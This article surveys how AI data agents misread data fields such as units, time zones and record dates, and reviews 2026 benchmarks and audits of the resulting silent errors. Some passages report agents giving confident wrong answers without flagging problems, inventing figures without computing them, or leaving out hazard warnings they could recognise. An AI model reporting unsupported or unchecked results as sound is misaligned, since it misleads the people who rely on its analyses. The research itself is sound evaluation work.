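# How AI data analysts misread data fields and reach confident false conclusions

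## What does it mean to misread a data field?

A data agent, or AI analyst, is a large language model that uses tools to inspect data and write and run code on it, then reports an answer in ordinary language. The data are usually in tables, such as those in a spreadsheet, a company database or a file exported from other software. Each column of a table is a field, and so is each named value in a single record, such as a message's `date` or a patient's `weight`. Field semantics means what the values in a field stand for, including the quantity, unit, time zone, event, population and coding rules.

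An agent misreads a field when the values are correct but it takes them to mean something they don't. If a column holds weights in pounds and the agent treats them as kilograms, the result is off by a factor of 2.2, even though the table is correct and the arithmetic may be too. Human analysts also make this kind of mistake, but Dutta and Moharir (2026) point out in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* that the people who receive a data agent's answer, such as business users, compliance reviewers and experts in fields other than databases, often could not reconstruct the query behind it.

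### From a question to a written finding

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes how a data agent that OpenAI runs for its own staff works. In January 2026, the agent ran on GPT-5.2 over a platform of about 70,000 datasets. One example question, about a test dataset of New York taxi trips, is which pairs of pickup and drop-off areas have the least reliable travel times, meaning the largest gaps between a typical trip and a worst-case one, and when those gaps occur.

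The agent begins by searching for tables that might hold the answer and looking at their schemas (the names and data types of their columns). It then translates the question's vague terms into quantities it can compute, here the median trip time for "typical" and the 95th percentile for "worst-case". It writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, runs it and checks the result. If an intermediate result looks wrong, for example because the query returned no rows, the agent changes its approach and tries again. Finally, it writes up a finding in prose, with a summary of its assumptions and links to the results.

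During the analysis, the agent has to decide what the columns mean. Suppose one column gives pickup time and another gives drop-off time. The agent can subtract one from the other to get the length of a trip, and this works in any time zone as long as both columns use the same one. But to find out when trips become unreliable, it needs local time. If the columns are in UTC, the world's reference time, a 6 p.m. rush hour in a New York winter appears at 11 p.m. An agent that mistook UTC for local time would rank the routes correctly but give the wrong time of day for the unreliable trips, and it would present both findings in the same report and the same tone.

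*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a checking system for data agents, lists the commitments an agent makes when it turns a question into code: the source, the scope, the field semantics and the statistical definition. A reviewer can see in the code which table the agent opened, which rows it filtered out and which formula it applied. But the code often doesn't show how the agent interpreted a field, because `SUM(weight)` is the same whether the agent assumes the weights are in pounds or kilograms.

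The agent may also have little more to go on than a column's name, its type and a few sample rows. Xu and colleagues quote an OpenAI employee who spends "tons of time" telling similar tables apart, since some include logged-out users and some don't. They conclude that a table's real meaning is found in the code that produces it, so an agent that looks only at the table will miss it.

### The main kinds of misreading

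Mistakes about units and scale are the easiest to picture. Google Analytics, which counts visits and purchases on websites and apps, lets customers export its records to a database. The export has one revenue field in US dollars and another, `purchase_revenue`, in local currency. An agent that totals `purchase_revenue` across countries adds amounts in different currencies, such as yen and euros, as if they were in the same unit.

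An agent can also misread time zones in the same export. `event_date` uses the time zone in which the customer registered the app, while `event_timestamp` is in UTC. For an app registered in Los Angeles, every event after 5 p.m. in summer falls on the next day in UTC. Daily counts based on the two fields will therefore differ, and grouping by `event_timestamp` will count events from the evening of June 30 in July.

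An agent can also misread a date by confusing the event date, when something happened, with the record date, when someone entered, reported or filed it. Plain, a customer-support product, shows a date beside each conversation thread in its queue. According to Plain's *Why does the thread list date not match the latest message date?*, this is the date the thread's status last changed or, for threads imported from another system, the date of the import. If a company imported five years of correspondence in one day, an agent could wrongly report a surge in conversations that day.

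A stock is an amount at one moment, and a flow is an amount over a period. If a warehouse holds 500 lamps every night for 30 nights, its stock is 500 lamps. An agent that mistakes the nightly count for a daily delivery will add up the counts and report 15,000. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) describes models making this mistake with a stock-on-hand field and reporting totals roughly a thousand times too large.

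An analyst can also mistake codes and placeholders for values. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a survey field for self-reported weight in pounds. Real answers run from 67 to 578, but the same column holds 7777 for the 13 people who refused to answer and 9999 for those who did not know. An agent that drops the 9999s but overlooks the 7777s will average 10,023 entries, and the 13 refusals will raise the mean by about ten pounds, which is a small enough error that the result still looks plausible.

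The last kind of misreading is a mistake about which population the rows cover or which denominator to use. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, includes confusing a racehorse with a start among its error types. In a table with one row per start, a horse that ran twenty times appears twenty times. An agent that treats each row as a different horse will compute an average weighted heavily towards horses that race often. OpenAI's similar-looking user tables can cause the same kind of mistake, since a rate per user changes when the denominator includes logged-out visitors.

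These kinds of misreading overlap. Google describes `event_timestamp` as the time at which Analytics received an event, so an agent that reads it as the local time of a click is wrong about both the time zone and the moment recorded.

### A collapse that never happened

Misreading a single date can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a forum's activity is the same every month. It gets exactly 100 messages, of which 50 go to threads opened that month, 30 to threads opened the month before and 20 to threads opened two months before.

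At the end of June, a manager asks a data agent whether activity is holding up. The agent finds a table with one row per message and a column called `date`. This column holds the date the message's thread opened, so every message in a thread has the same date. The agent assumes it is the date each message was sent. It counts the rows by month, gets 100 for April, 80 for May and 50 for June, and reports that activity has halved in two months.

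The April figure is complete: 50 messages sent in April, 30 in May and 20 in June all belong to April threads. May threads have had their 50 messages from May and 30 from June, but the 20 that will come in July do not exist yet. June threads have had only their first 50. In general, if a share *p*₀ of each month's messages goes to threads opened that month, *p*₁ to threads one month old and *p*₂ to threads two months old, then the count for threads opened in month *m*, taken at the end of month *T*, is

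$$100 \times (p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_{T-m}).$$

With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the formula gives the three figures above. It has no term for a change in how much people write, so the decline comes entirely from how long threads keep getting replies and from the day the agent happened to count.

If the manager asks again a month later, the collapse has moved:

| Month | Messages actually sent | Count by thread date, end of June | Count by thread date, end of July |
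|---|---|---|---|
| April | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| May | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| June | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| July | 100 | – | 50 |

May has fully recovered, June has partly recovered, and July now looks disastrous. Epidemiologists see the same shortfall in recent case counts. They call it right truncation and have methods to correct for it.

The false pattern also depends on where the file starts. If the file holds only messages sent from April to June, the counts by thread date are 20 for February, 50 for March, 100 for April, 80 for May and 50 for June. To the agent, forum activity now appears to peak in April and then fall. Wherever the file starts, every value in the `date` column is correct, since each thread did open on the day given. The counts are also correct as counts of messages by the month their thread opened. The decline is entirely an artifact, an apparent pattern that comes from how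 data were recorded or processed and not from the events they describe.

Real message data can be misread this way. In the workplace chat service Slack, a reply in a thread has two fields that look like dates: `ts` for the reply itself and `thread_ts` for the parent message that began the thread. Slack's *Retrieving messages*, a guide for developers, shows a sample thread whose parent message dates from 28 December 2016 and whose last of three replies dates from 30 December. All four messages have the same `thread_ts`. If the conversation had begun three days later, an agent that counted messages by year using `thread_ts` would have put the replies in the wrong year. Slack also cautions that `ts` is a message identifier that looks like a timestamp, although part of it does give the seconds since 1970.

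### A unit thirteen lines away

In the forum case, the agent could have found a second column and compared the two, but sometimes a row doesn't contain the information needed to interpret its numbers. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) studies the 2024–25 audited accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat, a 780-page public document in which table rows make up 86.8% of the non-empty lines. Some tables give amounts in lakh (100,000) of rupees and others in crore (10 million). The rows don't state the unit, which appears only in a header somewhere above them, such as "(Rs. in lakh)". The document has 666 header lines for lakh and 50 for crore. The median distance from a row to its header is 13 lines, one row in ten is at least 26 lines away, and the longest gap is 143 lines.

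A crore is a hundred lakh, so an agent that guesses a figure's unit without seeing the header can be wrong by a factor of 100. Tamang and colleagues mention an amount of Rs. 10,597.61 lakh (Rs. 105.98 crore) in a statement of loans. Most of the summary statements in the same book are in crore, so an agent that had read them could reasonably assume that 10,597.61 was in crore too, and the result would look like an ordinary sum for a state government.

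Many systems make this more likely because they cut long documents into chunks and give the model only the chunks that seem relevant to the question. When Tamang and colleagues cut the accounts into chunks of 800 characters, 67.4% of the chunks with table figures contained no unit. At 2,000 characters, the share was 18.0%. They then wrote a chunker that searches back through the document for the nearest unit and copies it into each chunk, which reduced the share to 0.3%. Even with this chunker, 28.9% of the chunks with figures had no header for the fiscal year, so a model could still mistake last year's amount for this year's.

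These percentages measure how often a model would have to guess, not how often it guesses wrong. The paper also tests question answering with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 51 questions, but all its chunk-based systems used the improved chunker, so the scores show little about unit errors. The evidence also comes from only one document and one tool for converting PDFs to text. The case still establishes that even a perfect reader cannot recover the unit from the row.

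### Failures that look similar

The Gujarat accounts also contain dirty values, meaning values that are wrong in the data themselves. The printed book gives some loans an interest rate of 11.00 per cent, but the conversion software put the digits in one table cell and the decimal point in the cell below, so the text reads 1100. An agent that takes this for an interest rate has understood the field correctly but has the wrong number. Such errors were rare, with a wrong magnitude in 11 rows, or 0.09% of those with numbers. The survey code 7777, by contrast, is a correct value that CDC entered on purpose, and anyone who reads it as a weight has misread the field.

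Models also cite the wrong cell or skip a row. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these data referencing errors. In one example, a model mistakes an entry in the "Organization" column for the name of an award. In another, a model goes through a table row by row and leaves out 23 October. The researchers tested nine models on questions about Wikipedia tables and had a stronger model check each response for these errors. At least one error appeared in 5.7% of responses from gpt-oss-20b, 14.0% from Qwen3-8B and 46.5% from Llama 4 Scout. Explicitly telling Qwen3-8B not to omit or miscite anything only lowered its rate to 12.5%.

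These were small or older models by the standards of late 2026, and they read the tables as text. A data agent that sums a column in code does not skip 23 October, but it can still misread what the column means. Rereading the table can correct a wrongly cited cell, but someone who doesn't know whether a column is in pounds won't find out that way.

In a coding bug, the agent's code fetches something other than the data it was meant to fetch. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) describes a search pattern that was meant to find a book's year of publication but matched part of its ISBN. Researchers make this kind of mistake too. Tamang and colleagues at first believed that a model had cited the wrong financial statement, then found that their own code had assigned about a hundred lines to the wrong statement because it did not recognise the format of the titles. They caught the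 error by reading the raw lines, and they say that such a false finding is most likely to survive when researchers expected it.

An invented number is one that an agent reports without any computation. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) has an error category for agents that described values and patterns from raw data without calculating anything. Yan and colleagues also put fabricated or unsupported data in a separate category.

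Misreading a field is hardest to distinguish from failing to translate the question into the right query. Mahmud and Kandogan (2026), in *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, gave 236 analytical requests to an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and judged that in 153 cases it ran a valid query that did not capture the idea in the request. For example, if asked for the intersections with the highest fatality rate, it might rank them by total deaths, which favours busy intersections. The agent may have correctly interpreted the column as a count but misinterpreted the word "rate". If it had instead mistaken the column for a rate, it would have written the same query and returned the same list, so the output alone cannot show which mistake it made. Anyone who classifies these errors afterwards has to use judgement, and different studies classify them differently.

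### Why no error message appears

A silent error is a plausible but wrong result that comes with no warning or failure message. Misreading a field usually produces this kind of error. A computer reports an error when it cannot carry out an instruction, such as when a column does not exist, a file is missing, or the code tries to add a number to a word. These are conflicts between the code and the data as stored. But a weight is normally stored without its unit, and a date without a note of which event it refers to. The database will therefore add pounds to kilograms or group messages by thread date without reporting an error, since both are valid operations on values of the right type.

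Checking its own work helps the agent only when a result looks odd. OpenAI's agent, for example, rechecks its query when it gets zero rows. The forum query returns 100, 80 and 50 for the three months, which is what a forum in real decline would produce, so the agent has no obvious reason to recheck it.

Dutta and Moharir show that a query that runs successfully may still be wrong. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a standard set of database questions, using three styles of prompt. Of the 300 resulting queries, 249 ran, but only 66 returned the reference answer. The other 183 returned a different result without an error. The set-up was deliberately simple, and a stronger agent would score far better. The failures also include missing filters and wrong joins between tables, and some questions may have more than one defensible answer, so these figures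 don't measure how often the model misread a field.

A right answer also does not prove that the agent read the fields correctly, because a wrong computation can produce the right number by coincidence. Of the 66 matching answers, 35 came from queries that failed an automatic check comparing their structure with the reference query's, though the check also fails some equivalent queries that it cannot recognise as such. In the forum case, counting by thread date gives the true figure for April, 100, so a manager who tested the agent's method on April alone would not find the error.

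## Do AI analysts notice defects planted in the data?

A data agent that misreads a field gets no error message, so it can catch the mistake only by noticing that something about the data looks odd. To test for this, researchers need to know what is wrong with a table, and the simplest way is to plant the defect themselves. Most planted defects are wrong values, whereas the values in a misread field are correct, so these tests measure a related skill. They still show whether an agent examines what its columns contain before computing with them.

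### How the RADAR benchmark defines the right answer

In *RADAR* (2025), Gu, Zhang and colleagues present a test from June 2025 that they built from real tables. Twelve data-science experts supplied the tables and a question about each, such as the average fare per mile in a table of New York taxi rides. After cleaning the tables, the researchers wrote code that plants one of five kinds of defect:

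- missing data, meaning blank cells
- bad values, such as -1, 9999 or `TEST`
- outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220
- inconsistent formatting, such as "22 lbs" in one row and "weight = 22" in another
- inconsistent logic, meaning cells that contradict each other, such as a trip that ends before it starts

There are 53 tasks. Each appears with different defects and in several table sizes, which makes 2,980 test instances.

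Every damaged instance involves three versions of a table. The clean table *T* is the original. The perturbed table *T*ₚ contains the defect, and it is the only version the model sees. The recovered table *T*ᵣ is what a careful analyst would have after dealing with the defect, either by dropping the row or by working out the true value from other cells. If *f* is the computation that the question *Q* calls for, the right answer is

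$$A = f(Q, T_r).$$

The researchers place each defect so that running the same computation on *T*ₚ gives a different answer or fails.

One of their examples has three taxi rides of 5.3, 8.2 and 7.0 miles, with fares of $18.50, $25.00 and $28.75. The mean fare per mile is $3.55. If the third fare is changed to -$1.00, an agent that computes with it gets $2.13. A fare of -$1.00 can't be right, and the real one can't be worked out from the rest of the row, so the analyst has to drop the ride. The right answer is then the mean fare per mile of the other two rides, $3.27. The original $3.55 would count as wrong, because nobody could recover it from the altered table.

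### Scores on clean and damaged tables

The main results cover 313 of the instances. The table below gives the percentage of exact answers from models that could run Python. Each percentage is based on about 50 tables, and all nine models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

| Model | Clean | Logic | Formatting | Outliers | Bad values | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 41.1 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 54.7 | 50.9 |
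| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 44.6 | 73.6 | 64.6 | 54.7 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 48.2 | 64.2 | 64.6 | 47.2 | 39.6 |
| o3-mini | 75.5 | 25.0 | 79.2 | 33.3 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 88.7 | 35.7 | 47.2 | 56.2 | 35.8 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 30.4 | 73.6 | 60.4 | 41.5 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.2 | 25.0 | 54.7 | 31.2 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9 | 17.9 | 54.7 | 27.1 | 26.4 | 28.3 |
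| Gemma 3 27B | 75.5 | 14.3 | 15.1 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 20.8 |

OpenAI's o4-mini answered 100% of questions correctly on clean tables and 41.1% on tables with contradictory entries. Gu and colleagues' introduction describes this as a 59% drop on perturbed tables, but that figure applies only to contradictory entries. Averaged over all five kinds of defect, o4-mini scored about 62%. Small differences between scores mean little, since o3-mini, for example, did slightly better on badly formatted tables than on clean ones.

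Some of the defects take more understanding of the fields to find than others. A model can find blanks and `TEST` without knowing what a column stands for, and it can find most outliers with a rough idea of what is plausible. Finding inconsistent logic depends much more on knowing what the columns mean. For example, a drop-off time of 8:15 is wrong if the pick-up time for the same ride is 8:45, but a model has to know what both columns record to notice. Other planted contradictions include a body mass index that doesn't match the person's height and weight, and a runner's rank that doesn't fit the finishing time. Seven of the nine models had their lowest score on this kind of defect.

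The researchers count mixed units as inconsistent formatting, a category in which most models did better. But in their examples, such as "22 lbs" and "22 pounds", the cell includes the unit. Someone who mistakes pounds for kilograms is usually reading a cell that contains only "22".

The models got these scores with a prompt that listed all five kinds of defect, with examples. The prompt also included instructions to correct flawed data where this was safe and otherwise to discard the row. An agent in ordinary use may get no such warning.

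Even so, Gu and colleagues saw models apply generic cleaning routines, such as dropping every row with a blank, without identifying the actual problem. Models also did this to clean data. In a table of motion-tracking records whose values were all reasonable, Gemini 2.5 Pro used a standard statistical rule to remove "outliers" and got the average speed wrong. In another case, o4-mini's code correctly computed an average of 52,786 nurses per state, but the model then redid the calculation in its own reasoning and submitted 51,738.

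### Whether a model finds an error depends on the row order

A model that gives a wrong answer on a damaged table may have missed the defect, or it may have found the defect and handled it badly. Zhang, Fan and colleagues separated these two failures in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (October 2026). Their annotators recorded every critical row in 154 damaged tables from the RADAR benchmark, meaning every row with an error that could change the answer. The researchers then asked three models (Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini) to list these rows. A model succeeded on a table only if it listed all of them, with no penalty for listing extra rows.

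This part of the study used 60 of the tables, with the critical rows moved to different positions. An average fare doesn't depend on the order of the rides, so moving rows changes neither the errors nor the right answer, but it did change what the models found. When the models read the table as text, GPT-5 Mini found all the critical rows in 43.9% of cases with those rows near the top and 60.6% with them near the bottom. Qwen Plus rose from 61.1% to 72.8%, and MiniMax from 47.8% to 59.4%. Spreading the critical rows out instead of keeping them together lowered the rate by 8 to 16 percentage points.

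With code, the differences shrank. Moving the rows from top to bottom raised the rate by only 3 to 7 points, and the confidence intervals for all three models included zero. A command that checks a whole column treats every row alike, so row order is mainly a problem for an agent that judges what a column means by looking at the data, for instance by printing a few rows.

### Why finding a problem is not the same as handling it

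Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when a model doesn't have to find the errors at all. They gave the three models each of the 154 tables in three forms: as it was, with a marker around every cell that mattered and was wrong, and with the repairs already made. These are the percentages of correct answers with code:

| Model | Original table | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
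| Qwen Plus | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

Marking the errors raised the models' scores by 8 to 11 points, which could be chance because the intervals include or touch zero. Repairing the errors added another 39.0 to 59.1 points. The models could do the arithmetic almost perfectly, but knowing where the errors were accounted for only a small part of the improvement.

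When a marker shows that a value is wrong, the model still has to decide what to do about it. If someone's body mass index is wrong, the model can compute the right one from height and weight. If a taxi fare is -1 and no other column gives the price, it has to leave the ride out. Dropping a row it could have repaired, or repairing one with a guess, changes the average. Gu and colleagues found that some models were much better at dropping rows than at repairing them. Using code, o4-mini got 67.6% right where it had to drop rows and 44.8% where it had to work out a value, while DeepSeek-R1 got 66.7% and 31.4%.

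The gap may overstate the difficulty somewhat. The markers put text around the numbers, and a common Python command for converting text to numbers turns such a cell into a blank, which leads an agent to drop a row it should have repaired. The scoring also accepts only one way of handling each defect. Gu and colleagues left out cases with several reasonable corrections, but an agent's answer still has to match theirs almost to the last digit.

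Conflicts between fields raise the same difficulty. Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim planted five problems in 100 records of 911 calls for *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (August 2026). In one, the written description of a call gave the time as 15:39:04, but the `timeStamp` field gave 16:39:04. A gap of exactly one hour is typical of a time zone or daylight saving error. To repair the conflict, a model must compare two fields it could easily treat separately, then decide which to trust.

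Working as a single agent, GPT-5 found and repaired the conflict without a hint. GPT-4 did so only after the researchers told it to compare the two fields, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed even then. All four models noticed a blank in a column where every other value was 1, but none completed the repair, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled the cell with "Unknown". Kashireddy and colleagues tested only one small dataset, so these results show what can go wrong but not how often.

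### Reading the same table in several orders

Zhang and colleagues turned their findings into a workflow. A program makes five copies of the table, with the rows shuffled differently in each. The model reads each copy in a separate conversation and lists the rows that may be defective. The program merges the five lists and passes them, the original table and detailed instructions to an agent that can run code. The agent must check each listed row against the data, then correct the value, drop the row or leave it alone before answering the question.

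In tests on all 313 tables with five models in August and September 2026, the method scored 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points higher than an ordinary code agent. MiniMax-M2.5 gained the most, rising from 32.6% to 51.1%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached the highest score, 67.7%, up from 59.7%. GPT-5 Mini's gain of 3.8 points could be chance. The method requires five extra readings of the table and an extra round of work for the agent.

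Shuffling clearly helps with finding errors. Qwen Plus found all the critical rows in 78.7% of cases when it read five shuffled copies of the table, compared with 58.9% when it read the table five times in its original order. The effect on final answers was smaller and less certain. Out of 313 answers, shuffling corrected 39 and spoiled 26 that had been right. With shuffling, Qwen Plus also raised many false alarms, flagging at least one row in 10 of the 13 tables where the reviewers had found no critical row. Even when it had found every critical row, it answered about a third of the questions wrongly (39 of 111).

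The workflow would do little to catch a misread field. Shuffling the rows works because some are wrong and others aren't, and a new order gives the model another chance to detect the difference. If a column is in UTC, every row is in UTC, so there is no difference between rows that would reveal the misreading.

### Scoring the data and the warnings separately

An analyst who isn't sure what a field means can still help by saying so. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (2026), Chen and Arifuzzaman built DiscRun-Bench, a test that gives credit for this. The agent has to prepare raw files for analysis. The test's hazards come from ten real datasets, including river-flow measurements, climate records and a register of US business loans.

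Each of the ten datasets has its own family of tasks, with 33 variants in total. In one variant per family, the prompt describes the task without mentioning a hazard. In most of the other 23, the prompt points the agent towards a particular hazard. Chen and Arifuzzaman also vary the documentation. With the same prompt, the agent gets either the data files alone or the full folder, which also includes notes, format specifications and lists of codes.

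Two programs score each run. One compares the agent's data with reference values. The other searches the agent's written answer for keywords that indicate a warning about each known hazard. The share of known hazards that the agent mentions is its caveat-surfacing rate. A run passes only if the data are correct and the required warnings are there. An agent gets partial credit if it converts the units correctly but doesn't mention them, or if it warns about the units but gets them wrong.

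Thirteen codes describe what went wrong in a run. One is for unconverted units, as when an agent treats tenths of a degree as whole degrees. Another is for look-ahead, which means treating a figure as known before it was published. For example, a statistics office may publish the March unemployment rate in April. An agent that uses that rate to "predict" something in March has confused the event date with the record date. A third code is for files whose format doesn't match their documentation.

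The researchers ran each variant once for the baseline comparison of four models. These are the numbers of runs that passed:

| Model | No hint, data only | Hint variants, data only | Hint variants, with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 10 | 16 of 23 | 13 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 10 | 13 of 23 | 13 of 23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 of 23 | 2 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 of 10 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 23 |

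The two weakest models mostly failed to submit an answer in the required form, so their scores are weak evidence of what they noticed. Haiku also lost some passes because, in 22 of 147 runs, it put an otherwise acceptable answer inside an extra layer of formatting that the scoring program could not read.

Sonnet's overall pass rate was 70% with or without hints, but hints helped on some tasks. On the loan register, it earned only partial credit after 19 steps without a hint, but passed two hinted variants in 11 and 16 steps. Documentation also had mixed effects. On a task that required merging several sources, Sonnet passed with the data alone but ran out of steps when it also had documentation files to explore.

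Hints made more difference to the warnings. In a separate comparison with three runs per task, Haiku mentioned 57% of the hazards when the prompt didn't name them, and 76% of those it had to report when the prompt gave hints. Its overall caveat-surfacing rate was 74%, against 85% for Sonnet, and a scaffold that made Haiku plan and check its work raised the rate to 90%. So Haiku could recognise many of the hazards it left out of its ordinary reports. Keyword matching is a rough measure, though. On one task, GPT-4o-mini's explanation repeated the documentation's vocabulary while its code did something else.

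How often the models mentioned a hazard depended heavily on its kind. Sonnet mentioned the unit conversion in all 19 runs that had one, and Haiku in 18 of 19. When outdated documentation described the wrong file format, Sonnet mentioned the mismatch in only 1 of 19 runs and Haiku in none of 18. The contrast could partly reflect the datasets, because among the main hazards of the ten families, unit conversion appears only in the climate records and the format mismatch only in the river-flow data.

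### Results for newer models

The models in these tests were old or small by late 2026. Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026), in *SleuthBench*, tested stronger ones in September 2026. They planted patterns in 1,000-row versions of six public tables and gave six models a Python tool and 76 questions each about data quality. The models answered 83.8% correctly, or 382 of 456. The individual scores were close together:

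| Model | Data-quality questions correct (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6 |

One of the eight kinds of question closely resembles a misread field. The researchers replaced a column's category names with neutral labels and moved some rows into an extra category that meant "unknown", but whose name didn't indicate this. The model had to identify that category from the unusual outcomes of its rows, much as an analyst might work out that 7777 is not a body weight.

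These questions direct the model to the defect, however. In some versions, the model is asked outright which label stands for missing values. In another, it is told that certain records have already been marked for review and is asked which column holds the marks. In the RADAR benchmark, the question is about something else, such as taxi fares or nurses' pay, and the model has to handle the defect to answer correctly. The high scores that Jia and colleagues report therefore mean that recent models can usually find a known kind of defect on request. It is still unclear how often they look for one while answering a different question, because the two studies used different tables, scoring and models.

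*AgentCheck* (2026) gives a simple example of the second situation, from July 2026. Five agents were asked for India's current population, and the researchers had inserted a 2011 census figure labeled with its year. Two agents noticed the year and gave the latest figure, while the other three reported the 2011 figure as current. Every agent in the study did worst on faults like this, where a tool returns stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without an error code. The best agent, a DeepSeek model, handled 29 of 40 such cases, compared with 76 of the 80 others.

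### What planted defects cannot show about frequency

Planted-defect tests estimate how often an agent mishandles a defect that would change the answer, but not how often such defects occur in real analyses, because the researchers put one in every damaged table. The share of real analyses that go wrong for this reason is the product of the two rates. o4-mini mishandled contradictory entries about 59% of the time. At that rate, about 0.6% of real analyses would go wrong if one in 100 had such a contradiction, and about 15% would if one in four did. The RADAR benchmark provides no evidence about which figure is closer to the truth.

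The test designs also affect *m* in different directions. Gu and colleagues told their experts to devise tasks that leading models would get wrong once the data were damaged, which raises the failure rate above that for a random sample of defects, but their prompt also warned the models about every kind of defect, which lowers it. Jia and colleagues discarded any table in which their software couldn't detect the planted pattern, so the models weren't tested on the defects that are hardest to detect.

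An agent can misread data that has no defects. In the forum table, for example, the `date` column holds the day each thread opened. It has no blanks, placeholders or outliers, every date has the same format, and no two cells contradict each other. An agent could carry out all five checks in the RADAR benchmark's prompt and still wrongly report that activity had halved.

DiscRun-Bench comes closer to ordinary work, since its hazards were in the datasets before the researchers used them. But Chen and Arifuzzaman put together the ten datasets to cover a range of known hazards, so the number of hazards in them doesn't indicate how many a typical company's tables contain.

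## What share of their errors comes from misread fields?

Tests with planted defects can't show how often misread fields cause wrong answers in ordinary work. In 2026, at least four research groups took a more direct approach by giving agents questions and sorting the wrong answers by cause. None of these four audits has a category for misread fields, so each gives only a rough idea of their share. The figures also depend on which errors the researchers counted and the total they divided by.

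### One count of errors, several percentages

In September 2026, Yan and colleagues audited DS-STAR, an existing data agent that analyses its files before starting a task and repeatedly checks its own work. They ran it with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,054 tasks from three public tests: 500 from DA-Code (data cleaning, machine learning and exploratory analysis), 450 from DABStep (questions about financial data) and 104 from KramaBench (questions about large, mixed collections of files).

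DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. On 405 of these it delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no problem, which makes them silent errors. On 84 of the 1,054 tasks it delivered nothing, leaving 970 deliveries. The most common kind of silent error, wrong scope or selection, made up 17.6% of deliveries, or 171 cases. The same two counts give very different percentages depending on the denominator:

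| Denominator | All silent errors (405) | Wrong scope or selection (171) |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors (405) | 100% | 42.2% |
| Runs that scored zero (580) | 69.8% | 29.5% |
| Deliveries (970) | 41.8% | 17.6% |
| All tasks (1,054) | 38.4% | 16.2% |

DS-STAR gave no sign of failure in 69.8% of the runs where it failed completely. This doesn't mean that 70% of its answers were wrong. For someone who has just received an answer from DS-STAR, the relevant figure is 41.8%. Even that figure leaves out some errors, because the audit covered only runs that scored zero, so the table excludes cases where the agent misread a field but still earned partial credit.

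Every row also depends on the mix of tasks. DABStep classes 378 of its 450 questions as hard. DS-STAR got 32.9% of the 450 right, so DABStep accounts for about 302 of the 580 zeros. An agent given simpler questions would presumably fail less often. But DS-STAR was the best of the six existing agents compared. It failed silently or delivered nothing on 46.4% of the tasks, while the worst agent did so on 83.0%.

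### Why the nearest category doesn't fit

Yan and colleagues assigned each silent error to one of five categories: wrong scope or selection, incorrect data transformation, miscalculation, faulty output, and data that the agent made up or couldn't support. The categories don't include field semantics, although the paper lists it as one of the commitments an agent makes.

The "scope or selection" category comes closest to covering misread fields. An agent that counts messages by the wrong date, for instance, assigns them to the wrong months. But the category presumably also includes agents that understand every column and open the wrong file or keep the wrong rows. It would also leave out some misread fields. An agent that mistakes pounds for kilograms has selected the right column and rows, so its error would probably count as a wrong transformation or calculation.

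Some silent errors don't involve misreading a field. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without specifying which rows belonged together, so the database paired each row in one ranking with every row in the other and returned 25 rows. In another example, an agent combined two tables and lost a year of data because that year had no match in one of them.

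Yan and colleagues don't say who sorted the errors or how often a second reader would have agreed. The 171 cases are therefore best treated as a loose upper estimate of the number of misread fields.

### Errors on government data

*Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting misread fields. It introduces DataGovBench, a test with 414 questions about datasets from public portals such as Data.gov. The tables average about 210,000 rows. More than half of the datasets come with supporting documents, such as a data dictionary, which states what each field means and how it is coded.

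The researchers categorized the wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, working inside an agent that writes Python and revises it when the code fails or the result looks odd. The agent answered about half of the questions correctly, and the published percentages are consistent with about 207 errors. In 3.9% of them, or about eight answers, the agent had a data dictionary but misapplied it. In another 4.3%, or about nine answers, it used the wrong table. This typically happens when a dataset has one table per year and, as with the units in the Gujarat accounts, the year each table covers is given only in the accompanying description.

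However, the two largest categories also contain misread fields. Filter errors make up 32.4%, and a common one involves tables that give population counts for men, women and the total. If a town has 500 men and 500 women, an agent that mistakes the total for a separate group will add all three rows and report 2,000 people, even though its code may have no bugs.

Transformation errors make up another 23.2%. Some are coding mistakes, such as failing to convert the text "1,234,567" into a number. Others occur when the software reads day-first dates as month-first, so that 03/04 becomes March 4 instead of April 3. In a 365-day year, 132 dates are valid both ways but mean different days. The software can misread these dates without an error message, moving them to a different month and sometimes a different quarter.

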